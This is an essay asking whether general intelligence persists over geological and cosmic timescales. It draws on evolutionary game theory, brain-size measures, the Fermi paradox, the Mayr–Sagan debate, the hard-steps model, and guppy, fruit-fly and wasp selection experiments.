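# Is general intelligence stable over very long horizons?

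## What would it mean for intelligence to be stable?

General intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many domains, as opposed to skill at a fixed set of tasks. Humans have a great deal of it, some other animals seem to have some, and people are now building machines that have it. Nobody knows whether high intelligence lasts once it exists somewhere. It might sustain itself for thousands, millions or billions of years. It might also undermine itself. Evolution could select it away, the beings that have it could wipe themselves out, or it could survive in beings that no longer care about anything that made it worth having.

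People disagree about this partly because the evidence comes from only one species. Intelligence gave *Homo sapiens* control of the planet very quickly by geological standards. Yet nearly all other living things, including bacteria, grasses and beetles, survive without it. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), the essayist James Miles puts the odds of a species evolving human intelligence at less than one in a billion and argues that natural selection limits intelligence in all other species. In his account, cleverer animals are better at cheating, so their groups stay too small for the division of labour that writing and scholarship need. He thinks humans escaped this limit through language and culture, but will now get no smarter because selection no longer acts on their behaviour.

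The billion is a count of species, not a measured probability. The last step also has an awkward consequence that Miles does not draw. When selection ignores a trait, harmful mutations build up and the trait decays. If Miles is right about culture, selection neither raises human intelligence further nor keeps it from declining.

### What counts as general intelligence

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions, including the psychologist W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems", and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that this formula combines skill at particular tasks with a separate capacity to adapt to unfamiliar ones. Evolution produces narrow skill all the time, so the doubt is about whether the capacity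 to adapt persists.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, distinguish modules, which are mechanisms with a fixed purpose, from abilities that an animal can apply to any problem. A digging wasp relies on a module when it measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. Although this looks like planning, the wasp has to restart the whole sequence if anything interrupts it. They find it puzzling that general abilities exist at all, because modules solve recurring problems quickly and with little effort. General intelligence relies on slow learning, produces useful behaviour much less reliably, and may need a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. So one would expect to find it mainly where the physical or social world is unpredictable, and it may depend on the world staying unpredictable.

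*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines general intelligence in machines as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people.

Some biologists doubt that general intelligence exists as a trait. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in scores. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply to Burkart and colleagues that this factor is an abstraction from the data and supports no conclusions about how minds evolved. This is a serious objection to ranking crows, apes and octopuses on one scale, but I think it matters less here, because a loose bundle of abilities can disappear just as a single trait can.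 On either view, we can sensibly ask whether humanity's descendants will still be able to solve unfamiliar problems.

### Brain size as a stand-in

Biologists often measure brains because they can't give problem-solving tests to extinct animals and have rarely tried with some living ones, such as baleen whales. Healy (2022) notes in *Adding the neuro to cognition* that brain size gives some access to species that no one keeps in captivity, and even to extinct ones, since a skull's volume can be measured by filling it with lead shot. The practice has some support from work, cited in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, in which self-control and general cognitive ability were strongly related to absolute brain size.

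Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, so researchers usually use relative brain size, or encephalization, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Human brains are about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our size, which looks right. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the same measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, though gorillas show greater cognitive ability. Among primates, absolute brain size predicts ability better than relative size does. In the analysis in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, body size appears to predict it better still, which the paper attributes partly to poor data on ability. *Arthropod Intelligence?* reports that jumping spiders, whose brains would fit on a pinhead, often behave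 in ways that people would call intelligent in a vertebrate.

Part of the difficulty is that brains do many jobs. Birds that hide food have a larger hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, and Healy interprets decades of experiments as showing that this improves particular kinds of spatial memory but not general intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025) would drop the single scale. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, they compare the search for the best brain measure to arguing over whether engine volume or the number of cylinders better captures how an engine works.

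Brain size is weak evidence of whether intelligence has persisted or declined. A lineage whose brains shrink may have lost some sense of smell or muscle control without losing intelligence, and a lineage may become less intelligent while its brains stay the same size.

### Capacity, bearers and values

"Intelligence lasts" can mean that the capacity persists, that its bearers persist, or that their values do. Each can fail while the others hold.

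Suppose humans settle into a world so safe and predictable that inherited routines meet every need. A million years later, their descendants still love their children and enjoy company, but none of them can invent a tool. The human lineage and much of what people valued would have survived the loss of general intelligence.

If humanity died out after creating artificial successors that reasoned at least as well and cared about the same things, general intelligence and human values would survive, but their original bearers would not. The Neanderthals are a partial real example. They disappeared as a distinct population while general intelligence continued in *Homo sapiens*, though we don't know what became of their values.

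Values can also be lost while intelligence survives. After a long history of competition, a human population with brains like ours could want nothing except to expand. In a more familiar version, brilliant machines that care about nothing we value replace humans. That world still has intelligence, but it has lost both our values and humans. Most people would consider it a catastrophe, but someone who only wants to know whether there will be intelligence in a billion years should count it as a success.

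Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others. For example, a fossil record of extinct large-brained species is evidence about whether the bearers of intelligence survive. A model in which clever strategies beat simple ones is evidence about whether the capacity persists, but it doesn't show what goals the clever strategists have.

### Two kinds of stability

Fitness is the rate at which a type of organism or agent leaves copies or descendants in a given environment, not a measure of happiness or merit. A trait's effect on fitness often depends on how common the trait is, which is called frequency dependence. The standard example is the sex ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces this example to the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher. When females outnumber males, the average male leaves more descendants than the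 average female, so parents who produce sons do better, and the ratio moves back towards equality. Cleverness may work the same way if its advantage comes from outwitting others, since that gets harder as the others get cleverer.

John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory to bear on such cases in 1973. Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, states the condition exactly. Write *E*(*X*, *Y*) for the payoff, in fitness, of playing *X* against *Y*. Then *I* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *J*, one of these holds:

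- *E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), so that a rare *J* does worse than the residents around it; or
- *E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*), so that a *J* which does equally well against residents loses ground once it starts meeting other *J*s.

The second condition rules out some Nash equilibria. Take a game in which two *A* players who meet earn 2 each, and players in every other pairing earn 1 each. In a population of *B* players, a lone *A* earns 1 like everybody else, so no individual gains by switching, and all-*B* is a Nash equilibrium. But all-*B* is not evolutionarily stable, because once a second *A* turns up and the two meet, they earn 2 each and *A* spreads.

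Maynard Smith adds that a game can have more than one stable strategy, in which case the starting population determines which one evolves. A world of clever animals and a world of dull ones might both be stable under the same rules. Other games have no stable strategy, and one simulated population cycled without ever settling. A strategy is also stable only against a given set of alternatives in a given environment, and both can change over a billion years.

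Strategic stability is a different property, which an arrangement has when agents who foresee its outcome have no reason to abandon it. van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, describes the underlying idea as a self-enforcing norm, because knowing about it gives no player a motive to deviate, and notes that equilibria in biology come from natural selection instead of the players' reasoning. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, use the phrase for a narrower technical notion with several further conditions. The looser sense is enough for discussing the long-run fate of intelligence.

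One of Maynard Smith's own models shows how much the results of reasoning and selection can differ. Two animals display at each other over a prize worth *v*. Whoever holds out longer wins, and the time spent displaying is a cost to both. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival can always exploit it. The stable strategy is to wait for a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose average cost is *v*. Its expected payoff is zero, because the contestants' combined costs equal the value of the prize on average. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings would toss a coin and let the loser leave at once, which is worth *v*/2 to each on average. The loser has no reason to cheat, provided the winner of the toss would hold out at a cost greater than *v*. Animals can reach an equivalent result without reasoning, but they need a visible difference to decide the contest, such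 as which of them arrived first.

Intelligence could have either of the two properties without the other. Selection might preserve intelligence in beings who, on reflection, would prefer to hand their thinking over to something else. Or it might be eroding intelligence in beings who notice and agree to stop it. Foreseeing the loss does not guarantee that they will prevent it, though, because if each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, they can all defect even when they foresee the bad outcome.

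### The silent galaxy

The only possible evidence from beyond Earth is that we see no alien civilisations, although the galaxy has had ample time to produce and spread them. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?" *Fermi's Paradox*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), gives the numbers behind it. The table lists them beside two rough figures from fossils, for the age of our species and the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

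| Span | Years | Multiple of the age of *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Age of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 1 |
| Lifespan of a typical mammal species | about 1 million | 3 |
| Time to settle the galaxy | 1 million to 100 million | 3 to 300 |
| Age of the Earth | 4.46 billion | 15,000 |
| Median age of Earth-like planets | 6.4 billion, give or take 0.7 billion | 21,000 |

On these figures, the typical Earth-like planet had a head start on Earth of about 1.9 billion years, enough time to settle the galaxy at least 19 times over. The planetary ages are estimates from the 2000s, but a moderate revision would still leave enough time to settle the galaxy.

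People read the silence as evidence about the fate of intelligence because, if civilisations arise often, something must stop nearly all of them from lasting or from spreading, and humanity has no obvious exemption. Ćirković says that the right explanation for the silence is certain to tell us something about humanity's future. That seems too strong, because if civilisations almost never arise, the silence is very little evidence of what happens to them afterwards.

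It is hard to infer from an empty sky how long intelligence lasts. If civilisations stay at home, the average number visible at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each stays visible. One new civilisation every million years, each lasting 10,000 years, gives an average of 0.01. So does one every billion years, each lasting 10 million years. The sky would probably look empty in both cases, but intelligence lasts a thousand times longer in the second. If civilisations do spread, early death can explain an empty sky only if it happens to practically all of them, so, as Ćirković says, one civilisation's nuclear suicide would not resolve the paradox.

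Human history can't settle whether intelligence is stable either. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about a third as long as a typical mammal species lasts, so a much less intelligent mammal would quite likely have survived as long. For nearly all of that time, humans had neither writing nor cities.

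## How rare are large brains and human-like intelligence?

Life has existed on Earth for about 3.8 billion years, and as far as anyone knows, only one species has built a civilisation. Perhaps natural selection usually works against high intelligence, which would be a bad sign for its future. Other explanations of the rarity would not be bad signs, and one is mildly encouraging.

### The argument between Mayr and Sagan

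In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, and Sagan, an astronomer, disagreed about what the rarity means. Their immediate subject was SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence by listening for radio signals.

In his opening piece in *Can SETI Succeed?* (1995), Mayr looked for intelligence across the tree of life. Bacteria and similar simple cells were the only life on Earth for two billion years and never produced it, nor did millions of species of plants and fungi. Animals branched into 60 to 80 major groups, and only the one that includes the vertebrates led to what he called genuine intelligence. Within that group, it arose in only one of about 24 orders of mammals. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed and that only one became intelligent enough for civilisation.

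Eyes have evolved independently scores of times, and Mayr could think of only two reasons why high intelligence hasn't. One is that natural selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species get along without it. The other is that it might be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy and partly because the human brain needed an unusual run of circumstances. He cites a suggestion that our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers' arms were free to carry babies who stayed helpless while their brains finished growing.

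Mayr never chose between these two explanations for why intelligence is rare, and for SETI he didn't need to, because intelligent aliens would be rare either way. But the choice matters a lot for whether intelligence lasts. A trait that selection doesn't favor tends to decay, whereas one that is hard to evolve may be a huge advantage to a species that has it.

Sagan replied that aliens need not resemble us. Any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope would count, and even if each evolutionary route to such a creature is unlikely, there may be a great many routes. He also thought that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal, and saw a trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that bacteria and plants should then have become smart too. Sagan replied that bacteria did, since they are our ancestors. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological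 Tests*, objects that Mayr obviously meant the bacteria that stayed bacteria, which have had about three billion years to become intelligent. The objection is fair, but Mayr's argument is still weak. A single cell has no room for a brain, so the failure of bacteria to evolve one is poor evidence on whether brains are a net advantage to animals that could.

Sagan's better argument was that the odds depend on whether one counts species or planets. Mayr treats Earth as representative when he counts the species that failed. But Earth, which has about five billion years left, has already produced a technological species, so counting planets gives one success in one attempt. Sagan argued that if a single planet is too little to generalise from, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is unjustified too.

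The figure of 50 billion species is weak in any case. Lineweaver, who sides with Mayr, estimates that about 100 million species have ever lived, 500 times fewer. Counting every species also overstates the number of chances for civilisation to evolve, because a new species of beetle hardly adds one.

### The encephalization quotient

The trend that Sagan saw in the fossils comes mainly from the work of Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and extinct animals. Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient, or EQ, the usual measure of relative brain size. *Indices of comparative cognition* gives the formula, which works with both weights in grams:

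EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

The denominator is the expected brain weight, so an average mammal scores 1. The exponent reflects how surface area grows with volume. A 70-kilogram human has an expected brain weight of about 204 grams and an actual brain weight of about 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of 6.6. The values below are from *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*.

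| Animal | Brain (g) | Body (kg) | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic pig | 133 | 149 | 0.39 |
| Horse | 599 | 514 | 0.78 |
| Cat | 37 | 5 | 1 |
| Rhesus macaque | 88 | 7.8 | 1.86 |
| Chimpanzee | 382 | 46 | 2.48 |
| Human | 1,300–1,400 | 70 | 6.62 |

A high score does not always indicate high intelligence, even though the order looks sensible. The same measurements put one-day-old piglets at 2.42, almost level with adult chimpanzees, because a newborn's brain is large for a body that has hardly started to grow.

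Another problem is that brain weight doesn't show where the neurons are. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists an EQ of 2.3 for the Asian elephant, in the same range as the chimpanzee. But according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's, and 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has twice the volume of ours but about a third as many neurons.

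### Long noses

Jerison's plot of EQ over the past 200 million years climbs steeply towards humans. Frank Drake, who in 1960 ran the first radio search for aliens, told Lineweaver that brains had improved steadily in all varieties of animals, right through the mass extinctions. Lineweaver calls this belief the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over once humans lose the power of speech.

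He thinks the trend is an artefact of how people chose the trait. Humans noticed that they have the highest EQ and then traced EQ back through their own ancestors. Any trait that is extreme today had to become extreme at some point, so its history will nearly always look like a trend.

To illustrate this, Lineweaver invents a "nasalization quotient", the length of the nose divided by the length of the body. Noses grew longer along the line leading to elephants, but stayed about the same length in most groups that split off from it. An elephant who traced its ancestors through fossils might wrongly conclude that animals in general evolve towards long noses. Humans using the same method could wrongly conclude that animals evolve towards a poor sense of smell, because the part of our brain that handles smell is very small.

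Jerison's plot shows the same pattern. Early mammals, insect-eaters, monkeys and apes each stayed at roughly the EQ they had when they separated from our ancestors. The plot also has a separate line for humans, while some of its other lines each represent thousands of species, which makes rising EQ look much more common than it is.

So a rise in our own lineage is no evidence that animals generally get smarter. Lineweaver also takes the flat lines as evidence that nothing selects for larger brains, but that inference is weaker, because brain size would also stay the same if the drawbacks of larger brains cancelled out their benefits. Three other lines on the plot did rise after splitting from ours, and any case for a general tendency has to rest on these: birds, dolphins, and a group made up of carnivores and hoofed mammals.

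### Did intelligence evolve more than once?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is the best-known defender of the idea that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions, a pattern biologists call convergence. Marsupials and placental mammals both produced sabre-toothed predators, and flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Conway Morris applies the idea to humans as well in his 2003 book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

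Evidence from several groups of animals partly supports him. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists abilities very similar to those of apes that evolved independently in elephants, in whales and dolphins, and in certain birds. These abilities include play, grief, altruism and a grasp of abstract number, though the brains that produce them are built quite differently. The cortex expanded differently in whales and dolphins than in primates, but *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* finds striking similarities in what the two groups can do and suggests that similar social demands produced them.

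Birds are more distantly related to humans, with a last common ancestor that lived about 310 million years ago. It had a tiny brain, with an EQ that Lineweaver puts below 0.1. Bird brains also lack the folded cortex of humans and many other mammals. Even Mayr, who was skeptical of convergence in intelligence, granted that ravens and parrots have the rudiments of intelligence.

The octopus is an even more distant relative, whose line separated from ours about 600 million years ago. The common ancestor was probably something like a small marine worm. *The Cosmic Zoo* says both cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) and vertebrates can learn to make tools. It also warns against using EQ to compare such distant relatives, because two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are outside its brain. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) calls cephalopods and vertebrates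 a traditional example of convergence, but leaves open whether the octopus brain has a vertebrate equivalent at all.

Lineweaver doubts that any of these cases are independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately did so over about 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for some 3,500 million years. They already had the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genes for building a head, and heads seem to have evolved only once. The same reasoning applies to brains. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago, had a small brain and a long-established set of genes for altering it, so it is not very surprising that two of its many descendants evolved larger brains.

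This is a strong argument about aliens, because they would share none of these genes or nervous systems. On Earth, it makes a second high intelligence more likely, because the remaining large-brained animals would still have both if humans disappeared. Evolution would start from a crow or a chimpanzee instead of a bacterium.

Even where large brains evolve, human-like intelligence might never follow. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. Living underwater without hands probably makes that harder, but this only means that a large brain isn't enough by itself. The abilities that evolved several times are roughly those of an ape, and the step from there to civilisation happened once.

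This makes it hard to accept the strongest form of Mayr's first explanation, that selection never favoured intelligence, because apes, elephants, dolphins and parrots all evolved so much of it. Selection may well favour intelligence up to about the level of these animals but no further.

### What any observer would find

Sagan's count of one success on one planet is flawed because whoever does the counting must live on a planet where intelligence arose. Of a trillion habitable planets, 100 billion would have observers if intelligence arose on one in ten, and 1,000 would if it arose on one in a billion. In both cases, all observers would find that intelligence arose on their own planet, so finding that it arose on ours tells us very little about the odds.

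This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe evidence compatible with our existence. It also affects how we interpret Earth's past. Mayr notes that intelligence would never have appeared if Earth had become too hot or too cold at any time in the past 3.8 billion years. Any observers would find that their planet had avoided such extremes for long enough for them to evolve, however rarely that happens.

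Some facts are free of this bias. Observers don't have to appear late in their planet's life or be its only intelligent lineage.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on how late humans appeared in the Sun's lifetime. Earth was about 4.6 billion years old by then, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. It is puzzling that the two figures are so close, because nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the life of a star.

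Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable forever. If it took far less than 10 billion years, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about 10 billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. He preferred a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than any star can keep a planet habitable. Nearly all planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would often appear well into the habitable period.

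On this view, the difficulty comes from a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Suppose intelligence needs *n* of these steps in order, on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*. The chance that one very rare event has happened by time *t* is proportional to *t*. The chance that *n* such events have all happened is proportional to *t*ⁿ, and requiring them to happen in order only divides this by a constant. So among the planets where intelligence evolves within the habitable lifetime, the share where it has evolved by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. On average, it evolves *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime, and the steps tend to be evenly spaced.

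With one hard step, intelligence appears halfway through on average, which roughly fits Carter's figures. Later climate research shortened the estimate of *T*. As the Sun brightens, Earth will probably become uninhabitable for land plants in one to two billion years, so we are about 80% of the way through, which fits four hard steps. Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008) quotes the Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson as saying that if we had evolved early in the habitable period, we might suspect that intelligence was likely, but we evolved late.

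The fit is loose, because even with a single hard step, one successful planet in five would get its observers in the last fifth of its habitable life. We also can't infer from the timing how improbable the steps are, because a step that happens on one planet in a hundred leaves nearly the same pattern on the successful planets as one that happens on one in a trillion.

### Missing oxygen and missing rivals

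Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These events are fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, but a trait can look unique for reasons other than improbability.

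A trait may seem to have evolved only once because the other cases died out. Plants and algae get their ability to photosynthesise from a bacterium that an ancestral cell absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never know.

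Alternatively, the first lineage to acquire a trait may stop others from acquiring it, by taking the resources or changing the environment. For example, the first photosynthesisers to release oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones before they could fully evolve the necessary chemistry. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by dominating the niche and driving rival lineages to extinction. Sagan similarly suggested that the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation.

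On this account, high intelligence is rare because it is so effective that the first species to evolve it suppresses any rivals. That would favor the persistence of intelligence, or at least of the first species to have it. Humans can explain why no second technological species has appeared since we spread, but before that there was no such species to suppress others. The most likely victims are also our close relatives, such as the Neanderthals, and whether modern humans drove them to extinction is still disputed. Even if we did, two kinds of human wouldn't show that intelligence arises easily in animals generally.

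Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared so late because Earth's atmosphere had too little oxygen for most of its history. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until 420 to 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

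This accounts for most of the delay, but it leaves 400 million years in which large animals had enough oxygen and none is known to have built a civilisation. If technological species appeared at a constant rate once there was enough oxygen, taking 50 million years on average, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years would be about 1 in 3,000. Other slow changes might explain part of the remaining delay, and the rate was surely not constant, since brains had to grow first. Still, oxygen alone doesn't explain enough of the delay to suggest that human-like intelligence evolves easily.

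Mills and colleagues also mention that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no evidence we could recognise. No one has found any sign of one. If there was one, intelligence would be less rare than it seems, but it would also have disappeared at least once, and its rarity today would suggest that it is fragile.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that Earth caused long delays and builds them into the model. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, because the early planet kept absorbing it. After complex cells appeared, more than another billion years passed before conditions allowed large animals. He treats these delays as forbidden periods, when the next hard step cannot happen. If they total *D*, the average finishing time becomes (*nT*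 + *D*)/(*n* + 1).

With *T* at 5.7 billion years and *D* at 1.5 billion, the average arrival time is 4.3 billion years for two hard steps and 4.65 billion for three. Humans arrived at about 4.56 billion, so Watson reduces the number of steps from four to two or three. He favours oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates us from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

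Watson concedes that the rival view is defensible, and both sides look to the same test. If there are no hard steps, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, but if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly find no oxygen produced by life on them. Oxygen can also build up without life, so finding it alone would not settle the question, but finding it together with a gas such as methane would be strong evidence that life produced it. Even that result would not show how hard it is to get from an ape to a civilisation, because it would only bear on photosynthesis.

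### Hard to reach, hard to lose?

A trait that is hard to acquire is not necessarily easy to lose. The origins of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and animals are leading candidates for the least likely events in the history of life. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis apparently evolved once and has lasted for at least 2.2 billion years. Complex cells have lasted for more than a billion years, and animals for more than half a billion.

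These traits that evolved only once are a biased sample. Humans could not have evolved without them, so they had to last at least until we arrived, and other traits that evolved once but soon vanished may have left no trace. The sample shows that a trait that is very hard to evolve can be very stable, but not how often this happens.

Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025), an essay by Richard Heinberg, credits Mayr with the view that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. Mayr made a narrower claim to Sagan, that civilisations are always short-lived. When a civilisation falls, the survivors' children are as intelligent as their grandparents were, so the fall of Sumer or of the Maya cities is no evidence that intelligence itself is unstable.

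The rarity of human-like intelligence would be a reason to doubt that it persists if selection favours intelligence only up to the level of an ape or a crow, and some unusual circumstance pushed our ancestors past that level. Human intelligence might then last only as long as whatever now sustains it. Showing this would require evidence about the advantages and disadvantages of intelligence, because a trait that is hard to evolve but stable afterwards would be just as rare.

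The comparison with photosynthesis also fails because human-level intelligence exists in only one species. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis now exists in hundreds of thousands of species and could survive the extinction of nearly all of them.

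## Do large brains help a species survive?

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In infants, the brain's share of energy use can reach 50%, according to Kawecki in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. An animal with a larger brain has to find more food or spend less energy on something else, such as growth, resisting disease or producing young.

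The benefits of a large brain might still outweigh this drawback. Some biologists test this by breeding animals for larger brains or better learning and recording what else changes. These experiments show which individuals leave more descendants, and so whether selection would keep a large brain in a species that has one. Other biologists compare species to see which ones died out. The two methods could give different answers, because selection could be shrinking brains within every species while the larger-brained species still outlast the rest.

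### Guppies bred for larger brains

The best-known experiment uses guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) explains that weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They then measured both parents' relative brain size and bred the next generation from the offspring of the top or bottom 20% of pairs. They kept three separate large-brained lines and three small-brained ones, so a consistent difference was unlikely to come from the quirks of one inbred family. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size.

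*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always fed each fish beside the same number of symbols. When they later put up the cards without food, large-brained females swam to the side with their number more often than small-brained females did. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) gives the reduction in offspring as 19%.

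The guppies' smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. Under this hypothesis, a species can support a larger brain if another energy-intensive organ shrinks. But in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals, because different species seem to make different trade-offs.

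Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the large-brained fish learned better. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that the large-brained ones might have been hungrier and tried harder. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got all their food during the trials, and that large-brained and small-brained females were about equally willing to eat an unfamiliar pellet. The pellet test included only 24 females, but Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, also found no difference in appetite or in how efficiently the fish digested their food.

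But the advantage doesn't extend to every kind of learning. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test of 96 seventh-generation females in which the correct choice kept switching. By that generation, the lines differed by about 15% in brain size and 12% in the number of neurons, but brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

To see whether larger brains keep fish alive, Kotrschal and colleagues built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half of them large-brained. Nothing hunted the fish for the first six weeks, and 99% survived. The team then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for 13 weeks. Among females, 50.2% of the large-brained fish and 43.6% of the small-brained fish survived. Among males, the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, too close to count as a difference. Large-brained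 males are also more colourful, and the team suspects this made them easier for the predator to see, cancelling any benefit from their brains.

The large-brained female guppies survived about 15% better than the small-brained ones but produced 19% fewer young. Multiplying the two effects (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93) gives them roughly 7% fewer young overall. This doesn't show that large brains are a net loss for guppies, because the two figures come from different experiments and the survival advantage would probably grow with more time among predators. The benefit and the loss are close, and which is larger depends on how dangerous the water is.

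Large-brained guppies die younger than small-brained ones when they are safe from predators and well fed. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept about 60 fish in individual tanks with plenty of food until they died. The small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average and the large-brained ones 1,044, or 18% less. (The abstract gives 22%, but that is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.) One possible reason is that energy used by the brain is not available for repairing the body, and these large-brained lines do have weaker innate immune defences. Faster ageing makes no difference to a wild guppy that a predator eats in its first year, but it could matter more in large, long-lived animals, which more often die of old age.

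### Better learning and shorter lives

Other experimenters have selected for learning instead of brain size. Kawecki's laboratory gave fruit flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For three hours, one also contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The experimenters then offered both fruits fresh, without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either fruit did not help.

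The original flies showed no learning that this test could detect. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well. After three hours, they still remembered which fruit had been bitter, while unselected flies had mostly forgotten after one. They also did better at a very different task, avoiding a smell that had come just before a violent shaking. Selection had apparently improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.

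But the larvae of these flies competed less well for food, and Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the adults died 15% sooner. They also tested the reverse and found that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% worse than normal flies, although the difference disappeared with age.

Fruit flies have the genetic variation to become better learners, but in nature they have not done so. Kawecki suggests that the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Mayr left open whether intelligence is hard to evolve or selection doesn't favour it. For a modest improvement in learning, at least in flies, the second explanation seems to fit. The much longer path to human intelligence could still have been hard.

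Parasitic wasps fit this pattern less well. In *No gains for bigger brains*, van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid (2019) studied a species that lays its eggs in fly pupae. For 25 generations, they bred from the wasps with the widest or narrowest heads for their body length. The large-brained lines ended up with 16% more neuropil, the tissue in which nerve cells connect, than the small-brained lines. The team then let wasps find pupae in the presence of either vanilla or chocolate, and tested days later whether they preferred that smell. The large-brained lines remembered no better than the small-brained lines in tests of more than 8,000 wasps, including unselected ones, and they also died sooner.

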